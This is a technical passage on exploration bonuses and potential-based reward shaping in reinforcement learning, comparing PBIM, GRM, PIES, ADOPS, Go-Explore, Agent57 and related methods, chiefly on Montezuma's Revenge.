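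Bad news can therefore have a negative value, even though the caterpillar was right to look. Most exploration bonuses reward both discoveries, so they are only a rough measure of the value of information.

Exploration bonuses can fail to track value at all when the agent watches a noisy screen. After an hour of static, the agent has learned nothing that helps it earn more task reward, so the value of information is zero. Standing in front of the screen also gives it no better opportunity to earn reward than before. A surprise bonus still rewards the agent for watching, as in the maze with the television. Even a bonus for information gain, which ignores static, can reward learning facts that are irrelevant to the task. In the machine with the alarm and the display, learning whether the alarm will ring has no value in this sense, because the machine gives no task reward.

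Rewards meant to indicate opportunity can also mislead. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi penalized for surprise. The penalty would sensibly keep the taxi away from erratic drivers, but might also keep it out of Times Square, where the advertisements are always changing. They say that displacement in Mountain Car is too weak a sign of how good the car's position is.

### Keeping the best learning algorithm

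The shaping theorem carries over to the larger state. The designer gives every history a potential Φ(h), and at each step the agent receives

F(h_t) = γ × Φ(h_t) − Φ(h_(t−1))

Lidayan and colleagues call a reward of this form a BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF. Over an unending life, the potentials cancel as before, and

expected composite return = expected task return − Φ(h0)

The last term is the same for every learning algorithm, so the best algorithm for the composite reward is also the best for the task. The theorem also includes the converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse algorithm optimal in some environment.

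This result applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer program adjusts the learning algorithm. The researchers tested it on a game with two slot-machine arms, one paying out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The learner had ten pulls to find and use the better arm, and then got a new pair. The outer program was slow to find learners that stopped experimenting early, so the researchers rewarded pulls of whichever arm had paid first. The outer program found the best strategy sooner when the number of such pulls was used as a potential, but when the same number was used as a plain bonus, it settled on learners that stuck too firmly with the first arm to pay. When a randomly chosen arm pays out on its first pull, there is a one in ten chance that it is the poor arm, and the plain bonus rewarded the learner for staying with it even then.

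The theorem is not enough for an agent trained in the ordinary way, because PPO in Mountain Car optimizes a policy for performance within one episode and does not account for how learning will develop over thousands of them. Bahrpeyma warns that a bonus can leave the best solution unchanged in a problem that includes the learner's internal state and still change it in the original task.

### Why the potential must be bounded and never fall

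The second theorem covers ordinary training, under two extra conditions. The potential must be bounded, and it must never fall during training. Let G be the task return of an episode, π* the best policy for the task, and π_t the policy with the highest composite return at training step t. Then for every ε above zero, however small, there is a step H such that at every later step t

expected G under π_t > expected G under π* − ε

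In words, an agent that maximises the composite reward late enough in training loses less than ε of task reward.

The proof looks at what remains when the potentials cancel over an episode of N steps that starts at step t:

γ^N × Φ(h_(t+N)) − Φ(h_t)

The agent cannot change Φ(h_t) during the episode, so its policy affects the added reward only through the final potential, Φ(h_(t+N)). Because the potential never falls, every policy ends with at least Φ(h_t). Because it is also bounded, it must eventually level off. After that, no policy can end much above Φ(h_t), so the added reward is almost the same for every policy.

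Both conditions are necessary for this argument. If the potential were the number of different pictures seen on a television with endless channels, it would never fall, but it would have no upper limit, so watching would raise it by the same amount in every episode. If the potential were instead the current prediction error, in an environment where that error has a maximum, it would rise whenever the agent looked at the television and fall when the agent looked away. A policy could then gain from it in every episode by ending in front of the screen.

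The theorem does not specify when H occurs, but the number of exceptions is limited. The record potential in Mountain Car cannot go much above 10, so it can rise by 0.1 or more in at most about 100 episodes. Those episodes could come at any time, and the agent might make its last discovery near the end of training. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy, because the potential also levels off when an agent stops exploring too soon.

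### A hundred levers

A simpler experiment shows the same mechanism without movement. The agent faces 100 levers. One gives a reward of 10 on each pull, and the others give nothing. There are no episodes, and gamma is 0.9. Lidayan and colleagues trained DQN agents with 32 random seeds per condition and used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential.

If the agent has tried n levers, pulling a new one adds 0.9 × (n + 1) − n, or 0.9 − 0.1n, to its reward, while pulling an old one adds −0.1n. The new lever's bonus is 0.9 higher, which gives the agent a reason to keep trying new levers until it finds the one that gives a reward. The higher count then lowers the bonus by 0.1 at every later step. The discounted sum of these reductions is 0.9, which cancels the original gain.

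Once the agent knows which lever gives the reward of 10, an advantage of 0.9 for a new lever is too small to change its choice. If it tries all 100 levers, the count stops rising and every pull adds the same −10, so the addition doesn't affect which lever it chooses. In the experiment, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents without it, and still learned to pull the correct lever at every step.

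The researchers compared this with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. The bonus was 10 times the entropy of the last ten pulls, calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when all ten pulls are the same and highest when all are different. The table shows averages per step for agents that repeat a fixed pattern of ten pulls, in which they pull each of the other levers at most once.

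| Pulls of the paying lever, out of ten | Task reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

The pattern with the highest total gives up nine-tenths of the task reward. The trained agents alternated between the correct lever and others, earning more composite reward but less task reward than if they had stayed with the correct one. Further training would not fix this, because an agent can keep earning a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls indefinitely, whereas a bonus for untried levers ends once it has tried them all.

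### What should happen at the end of an episode

The two approaches to fixing a bonus differ most clearly at the last step of an episode. PBIM, Forbes and colleagues' method, subtracts all of the episode's bonuses at that step. Lidayan and colleagues consider this inappropriate for potentials that measure the value of information, because what the agent observed is still valuable after the episode ends. Suppose the car raises its record from 0.4 to 0.6. PBIM would reward the agent for this and then take the reward back, although the agent keeps what it learned about climbing. The record potential instead carries over to the next episode.

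The objection concerns how well the reward guides learning, not whether PBIM's proof is correct. Keeping the final potential in the total also gives a weaker guarantee, one that is approximate and holds only eventually, because that potential depends on what the agent did. Where PBIM's conditions are met, its guarantee is exact and holds from the first episode.

Lidayan and colleagues do set the potential to zero when the learner's knowledge is no longer useful. In the slot-machine game, they did so after the tenth pull, because the next pair of arms was new.

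Their proof for ordinary training assumes that all episodes have the same length, which is not true of Mountain Car. Once the record stops rising, the record potential subtracts a little from the reward at every step, about 0.1 when the record is near 1. An agent that ended the episode 100 steps early would avoid a discounted loss of about 6. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted all the remaining losses at the final step. Without that adjustment, the agent would have earned more reward by ending the episode early. This is harmless in Mountain Car, where the agent ends the episode by reaching the flag, but it would encourage dying in a game where death ends the episode.

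### Rebuilding curiosity by hand

Many bonuses do not fit the second theorem as they stand. The prediction error used by Pathak and colleagues can fall as well as rise, so it cannot serve as the potential. Lidayan and colleagues show how a designer could replace it with two rewards:

1. An ordinary potential encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states. It equals the error of a fixed model in predicting features of the current state, much like RND with its predictor frozen. The agent cannot gain by remaining at the television, even if the error is high there.
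2. A potential over knowledge encourages the agent to improve its model of the environment. It equals the best accuracy the model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, again smoothed. Even if the set includes some random pictures, accuracy on it cannot keep rising while the agent watches more of them.

The designer can update the fixed model and replace the test transitions from time to time, so the agent doesn't run out of things to explore. Both must stay the same within an episode, and the test set must stay the same long enough for the accuracy to level off.

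The researchers tested this on a row of eight states, with the start at one end and the task reward at the other. In two states near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent at random between them. The agents used Q-learning, with episodes of eight steps and 20 training runs per condition. When the original curiosity bonus was strong enough, the agents reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no task reward. With the two replacement rewards, the agents found the task reward sooner than agents without a bonus and did not get stuck watching TV. Either replacement also worked alone.

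This is better evidence that the conversion is safe than that it helps exploration. The researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, giving it an error of 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the four furthest away. They intended this to represent a model that is already accurate near the start, but it also made the potential highest in the half of the row that contained the reward. They also chose the test transitions by hand. In a large game, a designer would need test transitions on which better predictions lead to better play, and these are hard to choose before anyone knows where the rewards are.

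## Montezuma's Revenge again: the corrections tested in a hard game

A game of Montezuma's Revenge can last for thousands of steps, while a trained agent can finish DoorKey, the hardest test the corrections had passed so far, in fewer than 40. Forbes and colleagues wanted to know whether a bonus that is safe in theory would still help in a game like this, where an agent struggles to score without a bonus. They applied three existing corrections to RND's bonus, and none beat plain RND. They then designed a new correction, and one version of it did somewhat better than plain RND.

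### A deduction that grows with the length of the game

PBIM lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last step of an episode and then subtracts them all. Forbes and colleagues trained one agent with normalised PBIM and one with unnormalised PBIM, and neither ever scored a point.

The failure comes from how PBIM compensates for discounting. To cancel a bonus from the first of N steps, it must divide that bonus by gamma to the power N − 1 before subtracting it. The table shows how large a bonus of 1 becomes after this division.

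| Steps in the episode | Deduction at gamma 0.99 | Deduction at gamma 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 640 | 615 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 2.7 |
| 4,500 | about 4 × 10^19 | 90 |

Discounted back to the first step, each of these deductions is worth exactly 1, so the proof still holds. But the training algorithm has to learn from the undiscounted number. After 1,000 steps, a single early bonus produces a final reward of about −23,000, which is so large that the reward for a key or jewel makes no practical difference. At 4,500 steps, the cap on episode length in these experiments, the deduction is many orders of magnitude larger.

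According to Forbes and colleagues, these rewards drove the agent's action probabilities to extremes, and the agent ended up standing still. Once an agent chooses the same action almost every time, it stops trying actions that could improve its policy. Subtracting the average bonus first, as normalised PBIM does, makes the final total smaller, but the same factor still multiplies the remainder.

Each version was run only once, which would normally be weak evidence, but by the arithmetic the same failure should occur in any game this long unless gamma is higher. With a gamma of 0.999 the deductions would be manageable, but Burda and colleagues had found that using that value for the bonus made agents trained on both the bonus and the game's reward play worse.

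GRM with a short delay avoids such large deductions. A delay of one step worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, whereas a delay of ten had been the most reliable in DoorKey. The GRM agents learned to score, but they did worse than agents with plain RND (p = 0.009 with normalisation and p = 0.031 without). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the two methods were equally good.

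The short delay may explain why GRM fell behind. These corrections encourage exploration only until the critic learns about the deduction, which happens almost at once when the delay is one step. A new room then has little influence on the agent's choices many steps earlier, when it has to set off in the right direction.

### Fading the bonus to zero

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) takes a simpler approach: it uses the bonus early in training and then removes it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, designed it for advice from a person or another program, such as an extra reward for moving right or down in a grid. The agent learns one set of values for the task reward and another for the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest

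task value + ξ × advice value

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches zero.

Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge can either leave a room or jump over a skull. Leaving has a task value of 1.0 and a bonus value of 0.3, and jumping has a task value of 0.6 and a bonus value of 0.9. With the bonus weight ξ at 1, jumping has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3. With ξ at 0.5, leaving has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.05. When ξ is below two-thirds, the bonus no longer makes the agent choose the action with the lower task value.

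Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a grid of four squares, a larger grid and balancing a pole on a cart. PIES sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent on the small grid still found the best policy when the advice was bad. But how quickly the advice should fade depended on how good it was. On the small grid, they faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this as the method's weakness, because a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

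Forbes and colleagues set the schedule so that the bonus would reach zero exactly halfway through training, when the guarantee that it no longer affects the best policy would take effect. The agents did well at first, but their performance fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and did not recover in the second half of training.

One possible reason agents lose the ability to collect rewards they had already found is that PPO keeps changing the policy throughout training. When rewards are hundreds of steps apart, a harmful change may go uncorrected for so long that the agent rarely reaches the rewards that would correct it.

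The PIES runs also provide evidence about whether dancing with skulls lowered RND agents' scores. PIES switches the bonus off during training, and the score went down. If the bonus had mainly been distracting agents that otherwise knew how to play, removing it should have raised their scores. The agents apparently still needed the bonus to keep playing well, though it may also have been distracting them.

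### Changing the bonus only where it would change the choice

PBIM and GRM preserve the best policy by making the total added reward independent of the agent's actions. This is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can favour a worse action without making it the agent's first choice. The new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), does not change such a bonus.

ADOPS has to meet two conditions. Any action that is best for the task must remain best after the agent receives the bonus, and any action that is worse for the task must remain worse. It works as follows:

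1. One critic estimates future task reward and another estimates future bonuses, as in RND.
2. For each action the agent takes, the algorithm compares the action's task value with the task value of the state, which is the average over the actions the current policy might choose.
3. It adds the action's bonus value to its task value, and compares this sum with the same sum for the state. The bonus value includes the bonus for this step and the discounted bonuses expected later.
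4. If the action is below average for the task, but its sum is not below the state's sum, the algorithm lowers the bonus until the action's sum is just below it. The margin is a small number, ε.
5. If the action is at least average for the task, but its sum is below the state's sum, the algorithm raises the bonus until the two are equal.
6. In all other cases, the bonus stays the same, apart from a tiny reduction if a below-average action is already within ε of the state's sum.

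In the example of the room and the skull, suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time, and ε is 0.01.

| | Leave the room | Jump over the skull | State (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bonus value | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Correction to the bonus | +0.10 | −0.11 | |
| Corrected sum | 1.40 | 1.39 | |

Before the correction, the agent would have learned to jump. After it, leaving is slightly better. If the bonus value of jumping had been 0.6 instead of 0.9, the original sums would have been 1.3 for leaving and 1.2 for jumping. That order is already right, so ADOPS would have changed nothing.

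Because the corrections are as small as possible, they can also leave the two actions almost tied. Leaving is better by 0.4 in the task itself but by only 0.01 in the corrected sums, so an error of 0.01 in a critic's estimate could hide the difference.

### What the proof assumes

Ideally, ADOPS would use the values of the best policy for the task, but these are unknown during training, so the practical version uses the critics' estimates for the current policy. Forbes and colleagues prove that this version also preserves the set of optimal policies, provided the critics are accurate. Bahrpeyma points out that the proof also assumes training converges only to stable policies.

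If the agent always jumps over the skull, the state's task value is 0.6 and its bonus value is 0.9. The sum is 1.5, the same as for jumping. ADOPS raises the sum for leaving from 1.3 to 1.5, so the two actions tie and the agent has no reason to change. But if the agent leaves even occasionally, the average task value rises above 0.6, jumping becomes a below-average action, and leaving moves ahead by 0.01. Always jumping is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and the proof works only if training does not stop there.

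Accurate critics are hardest to get early in training. If the agent has never found the reward outside the room, the task critic may wrongly value leaving at 0.5. Jumping, at 0.6, then looks better for the task as well, so ADOPS makes no correction.

Even a correct estimate can be unhelpful before the agent has any chance of scoring. If both actions have a task value of zero, ADOPS treats both as average for the task and raises the bonus value of leaving from 0.3 to 0.6, the state's average. Jumping stays at 0.9, so the correction halves the difference that guides exploration.

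A variant called ADOPES addresses the early stage of training by starting with the ordinary RND bonus and giving the correction more weight as the critics improve. PIES gradually removes the bonus, whereas ADOPES keeps it and gradually limits its influence on the agent's choices. Until the correction has its full weight, the bonus can still change the best policy. At half weight, for example, jumping over the skull would still score higher, at about 1.45 to 1.35.

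### The results and how far to trust them

The table shows how each method compared with plain RND.

| Method | Runs | Compared with RND | Reported p-value against RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, each version | 1 | Never scored | |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Worse | 0.009 |
| GRM, not normalised | 10 | Worse | 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | Better early, worse by the end | |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher average | |
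| ADOPES | 20 | Higher average | 0.038 |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher average | |

All three versions of the new method had a higher average than RND, but Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, and it is weaker than it looks because three versions were compared with RND. The simplest adjustment for three comparisons multiplies the p-value by three, which gives about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

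The evidence that the new methods beat PIES is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions. However, the PIES agents had no bonus for half of their training. The comparison therefore shows that keeping a corrected bonus is better than removing the bonus on this schedule, but not that the correction improves on a well-chosen bonus.

The size of RND's bonus is the main reason for doubt. Forbes and colleagues did not tune its coefficient and suspect it was too high. The early success of PIES supports this suspicion, since its coefficient passed through lower values as it fell to zero. They added the version of ADOPES with half the bonus to benefit from a lower coefficient from the start, but they did not compare against a plain RND agent with a tuned coefficient. ADOPS often lowers the bonus for actions that are bad for the task, so it might do well partly by shrinking a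 bonus that was too large.

Burda and colleagues clipped each task reward to between −1 and 1, whereas Forbes and colleagues rescaled the game's points without clipping them. A coefficient that worked with clipped rewards may not work with rescaled ones, and scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

For the same reason, the results don't show how many points the agent lost by dancing with the skulls. ADOPES should discourage dancing whenever the task critic detects a better option, and its higher score would be expected if dancing had been losing the agent points. But a lower coefficient could have produced the same gain by giving the task reward more weight in general.

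The study also covers only one game. Taïga and colleagues had found that bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge often fail in other games, and a correction that works in Montezuma's Revenge could fail in them too. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review still cites only the original experiments for ADOPS's performance in this game.

### Preserving the best policy and learning it

PBIM provably left the game's optimal policy unchanged, but its agent stood still. The proof compares the returns of complete policies, as if someone could calculate them all and pick the highest. A learning agent has to find the optimal policy through a series of noisy updates, and a correction that preserves that policy can still prevent the agent from learning it.

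Bahrpeyma makes a similar point about the whole family of theorems, which prove that an added reward is safe but not that it is useful. He gives an example from a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko, who added a constant to every potential. This changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so in theory it shouldn't matter, but in experiments with neural networks it measurably changed how well the shaping worked. With gamma at 0.99, adding 10 to every potential subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each ordinary step, and a network has to learn that these small losses don't matter.

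Behboudian and colleagues had come across the gap five years earlier. Before proposing PIES, they repaired the 2015 method for turning advice into potentials so that it preserved the best policy. On the four-square grid, an agent using the repaired method with good advice learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potentials kept changing as the agent learned, so the amount the algorithm used to correct an action's value no longer matched the amount it had added earlier. For a time, this mismatch discouraged the actions that the advice recommended.

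The problem also appears in robotics, with rewards that engineers design by hand instead of exploration bonuses. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, trained simulated robots on 29 tasks, such as running, opening doors and handling objects. Agents that used the engineers' reward as a potential did no better than agents with only the task reward. Agents trained directly on the engineers' reward, without the guarantee that a potential provides, generally did better than both.

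Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee that the best policy stays the same rarely holds in practice, but their results don't show this. The best policy may well have stayed the same, and training may have failed to find it. Even a sensible measure of progress can make a poor potential function, as displacement did in Mountain Car.

Their own method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), replaces the guarantee with a weaker requirement. Like EIPO, it gives the task reward more weight whenever the main policy does worse on the task than a second policy, but it trains that second policy only on the added reward, whereas EIPO uses only the task reward.

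This difference could matter a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge. In the EIPO experiments, agents trained only on the task reward scored almost nothing there, so requiring an agent to do at least as well rules out very little. An agent trained only on RND's bonus is harder to match. Lee and colleagues report that HEPO with RND's bonus outscored EIPO, and that HEPO needed only about 400 million frames to match the score Burda and colleagues had reported for RND after 2 billion. Lee and colleagues took that RND score from the earlier paper instead of retraining RND under the same conditions, and they did not compare HEPO with ADOPS.

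Potential-based shaping can still work in Atari games when the potential suits the learner. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential and reports faster training across a suite of Atari games. This avoids having to design a potential for each game. But until the agent finds its first task reward, its estimates contain no information about where that reward is, so the potential cannot guide it there.

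## Go-Explore, Agent57 and tree search: keeping the bonus out of the final policy

The corrections described so far change the bonus so that an agent trained on it should still try to score points. Another approach uses novelty only to gather experience, and the game's score to choose which behaviour to keep. Some of these methods use no exploration bonus, while others train many policies in parallel with bonuses of different sizes.

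### Losing the frontier

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) blames the failures of earlier exploration methods mainly on two problems it calls detachment and derailment.

Detachment means the agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose a room has two doors, and the agent explores ten rooms beyond the left one. The bonus there shrinks, so the agent turns to the right door, and as its network learns the rooms on that side, it forgets the route on the left. An eleventh room on the left may still be new, but the ten familiar rooms before it no longer give a bonus. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, a bonus of 1 for reaching the new room 500 steps away has a discounted value of less than 0.01 at the start.

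Derailment happens when an agent has learned where to go but its own exploratory actions take it off course. An agent that acts at random 1 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of completing a 300-step route without a random action. Lowering the rate to 0.1 per cent raises that chance to 74 per cent, but the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

### Return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of places it has reached and works as follows:

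1. The algorithm picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has seen less often.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way. In the main Atari experiments, it does so by loading a saved state of the emulator, the program that runs the game.
3. From there it takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
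4. It adds any new places to the archive. If it has reached a known place with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old record.

In the Atari experiments without game-specific knowledge, the chance of picking a place is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. This is nearly the same formula as the count bonus, but it only determines where to search next. Policies never receive it as a reward, so they can't learn to collect it.

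The places in the archive are cells, which are groups of similar screens. The algorithm shrinks each screen to a small grey image with few shades, and screens that then look identical share a cell. If the images are too detailed, almost every screen becomes a new cell, and if they are too coarse, different rooms merge. Go-Explore therefore keeps testing new image sizes on a sample of recent screens and scores each one by

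evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Evenness measures how equally the screens are spread over the cells, n is the number of cells, and T is the target number of cells. A setting that produces four times the target number loses half its score.

This search produces recordings of successful games, but replaying them would fail if the game changed slightly. A second phase turns them into a policy with the method that Salimans and Chen had used on a human recording. The agent first practises from a point near the end of a recorded game, and the starting point moves back as the agent succeeds. The game has sticky actions in this phase, and the agent learns from the game's own rewards.

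### What Go-Explore achieved

Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies for eleven games that were hard to explore or in which earlier agents scored below the human average. Each search run used 2 billion frames, and each policy learned from ten runs, usually over another 10 billion frames. The table shows seven of the games. "Earlier best" covers only agents tested with sticky actions.

| Game | Average human | Earlier best | Best recordings | Final policy |
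|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |

The final policy beat the average human in all eleven games, though its margin in Pitfall! was narrow. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored much higher than the recordings it had learned from, because the second phase is better than the first at fine-tuning for score.

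Scores rose much higher when the researchers defined cells by the room, the player's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) had described an early version a year before that used such information and averaged over 650,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The later version averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall! it averaged 102,571 out of about 112,000 possible points.

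An experiment with a simulated robot arm compared Go-Explore more directly with a bonus. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count bonus found none in 2 billion, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore. It received a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore's search found successful recordings for all four shelves in 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy.

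Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure of the count bonus to derailment. That is plausible, since a grasp is easy to disturb. But only Go-Explore could reload saved states, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### The objection about saved states

The usual objection to Go-Explore's Atari results is that they rely on restoring saved states, while a player of a real game or a robot in a real kitchen cannot return to an earlier moment. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most reinforcement learning already takes place in simulators, which can save and restore their state, and that the policy doesn't need to restore states once it is trained.

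Go-Explore also has a version without saved states. It trains a policy to return to a chosen cell, with a reward of 1 for each successive cell it reaches on the recorded route and 3 for the last one. Once there, the agent either acts at random or uses the same policy to head for another cell. Using the policy uncovered about four times as many new cells as random actions did, because a policy that has learned to pass one kind of obstacle can pass it elsewhere.

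This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, with sticky actions throughout. Go-Explore can therefore work without reloading saved states, although these tests used the cells based on game knowledge. With the same kind of cells, the version that reloads saved states scored about 18 times as high in Montezuma's Revenge and 5 times as high in Pitfall!. The version without saved states also trains its policy on a composite reward again, adding a reward for retracing a recorded path to the game's points. This added reward doesn't attract the agent to noise, but it leaves exploring and scoring less completely separated.

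### Thirty-two policies in one network

In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained 32 policies with different weights on the exploration bonus (beta), from 0 to 0.3. They measured the agent's score with the policy whose beta is 0, which learns from the task reward alone.

Their bonus has two parts. The first compares the current screen with the most similar screens from the same episode, using inverse-dynamics features, and shrinks as similar screens accumulate. The second multiplies the first by a number between 1 and 5 that depends on RND's prediction error. RND's part fades over training, but the memory of screens starts empty in every episode, so the bonus never disappears. A policy trained on this bonus may stay distorted permanently, as with the counter that restarts each episode. Badia and colleagues included the policy with beta at zero for this reason.

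A single network represents all 32 policies and takes beta as an input. In the standard version, each policy learns only from games played with its own beta. Letting policies learn from one another's games slightly lowered scores in hard-exploration games. The policy without a bonus seems to benefit mainly from what the shared network has learned about the game, such as how to recognise a ladder or survive a jump.

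The table compares three agents, with each agent's results averaged over three runs. All three agents are based on R2D2, a descendant of DQN that has a memory and learns from many games in parallel.

| Game | No bonus | One policy with the bonus | 32 policies, tested at beta 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
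| Venture | 2,000 | 876 | 1,700 |
| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent without a bonus played almost perfectly and the one with a bonus lost badly. An earlier curious agent with no task reward had learned to prolong rallies instead of winning them, and this agent may have done the same, even though it was also rewarded for winning. Badia and colleagues do not report its composite return, so we can't rule out that it simply failed to learn. But the 32-policy agent used the same bonus and won nearly every point when it played with beta at zero.

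In Breakout and Beam Rider, the 32-policy agent did worse than the agent without a bonus. Badia and colleagues suspect that, because the policies share a network, features learned for the bonus interfere with learning to score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy outscored the policy with beta at zero, which was trained only on points. Scoring more than about 16,000 points requires entering the second level after a long series of moves that bring no immediate points, and the policy with beta at zero had not learned to make those moves.

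### Letting the score choose the policy

Never Give Up gave every policy the same amount of play, whether or not the policy was useful. A month later, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a program that chooses among the 32 policies at the start of each game. Each policy has its own beta and its own discount factor, up to 0.9999.

The program is a bandit algorithm, which chooses a policy for each game using the final scores of earlier games. During training, it picks at random half the time. Otherwise, it favours policies that have scored well or seldom been tried in the last 160 games. A separate bandit, which picks at random only 1 per cent of the time, chooses the policies for the games that measure the agent's performance.

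The bonus therefore affects how each policy plays but not which one the agent finally uses. A policy that collects the bonus and neglects the task gets a low score, so the bandit for testing avoids it. The designers also don't have to find one beta that suits every game and every stage of training. In Gravitar and James Bond, exploratory policies scored best at first and less exploratory ones scored best later. In Hero, a policy with a high beta scored best throughout, so the bonus can remain in the final policy, but only if that policy earns more points than the others.

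Badia and colleagues also gave the task reward and the bonus separate value networks. They tested this change in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with a coin placed at random. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. If every new square gave a bonus of 1 and beta were 0.3, an agent that found a new square on each of 200 steps would have a composite return of about 26 at a gamma of 0.99. With a bonus like this, the best policy is to avoid the coin.

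An agent with 32 policies should learn to avoid the coin when beta is high and to fetch it when beta is zero. With one shared network, the coin-fetching policy got worse as the largest beta increased, because the network had to represent very different values for the same squares. With separate networks, that policy worked over a much wider range of betas. Separating the networks also raised the agent's score in Surround from the level of random play to nearly perfect. In that game, trapping the opponent wins a point but also returns the player to a familiar starting position.

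Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the Atari collection. Never Give Up had beaten it in 51. But R2D2 reached 54 without a bonus when a bandit chose its discount factor, so improvements other than the bonus account for much of Agent57's breadth. Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it in Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

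Agent57's successor, MEME, learns faster. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 averaged 2,778 points in Asterix after a billion frames, while MEME averaged 861,781 after 200 million. In Alien, though, MEME's score after a billion frames was a third of Agent57's after 90 billion.

### Search without training a policy

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that training a policy to reach new states wastes effort. The bonus changes as the agent explores, so the policy has to keep adjusting, and by the time it has learned to reach a state reliably, that state is no longer new. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), uses RND's prediction error to direct a search and trains no policy until the search is over.

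The search runs many copies of the game at once, which the paper calls particles. For Montezuma's Revenge there were four groups of 32, and each group worked as follows:

1. Each particle picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. It stops early if it earns points or loses a life.
2. The algorithm saves the state of every surviving particle, with a link to the state it came from.
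3. Among the survivors, it finds those with the highest score and picks the one with the largest RND error as the winner.
4. Particles that lost a life restart from the winner's state. The other survivors carry on from where they are.
5. If every particle lost a life, each goes back one to three saved states and tries again.
6. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's state.

A group whose best score falls behind that of the leading group also moves to the leader's state.

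RND's error only breaks ties between particles with equal scores, so the method needs no beta and a large error can never outweigh a point. Ties are common in games with sparse rewards, so novelty still decides most of the search. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked the winner at random instead, the search did not complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

Copying the survivors helps in the corridor with a pit beside every square. A single agent that guesses at each of twenty squares succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 32 particles, about half fall into the pit at each square and restart from the survivors' positions. The chance that all 32 fall at the same square is about one in four billion, so the group almost certainly reaches the end after 20 rounds, or 640 moves.

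Mhammedi and Cohan analyse a harder case, in which a wrong turn leads into a branching trap that kills two-thirds of its particles at each step. If a share x of the particles is on the right path, the expected share after the next step is

3x / (2 × (1 + 2x))

Starting from 1, this gives 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and the value never falls below 1/4. The number of particles needed grows only with the logarithm of the path's length, whereas the size of the whole tree doubles with each level. The example depends on the traps being deadly. Particles in a side room where nothing happened would survive, and the search would need the RND error to lead it away.

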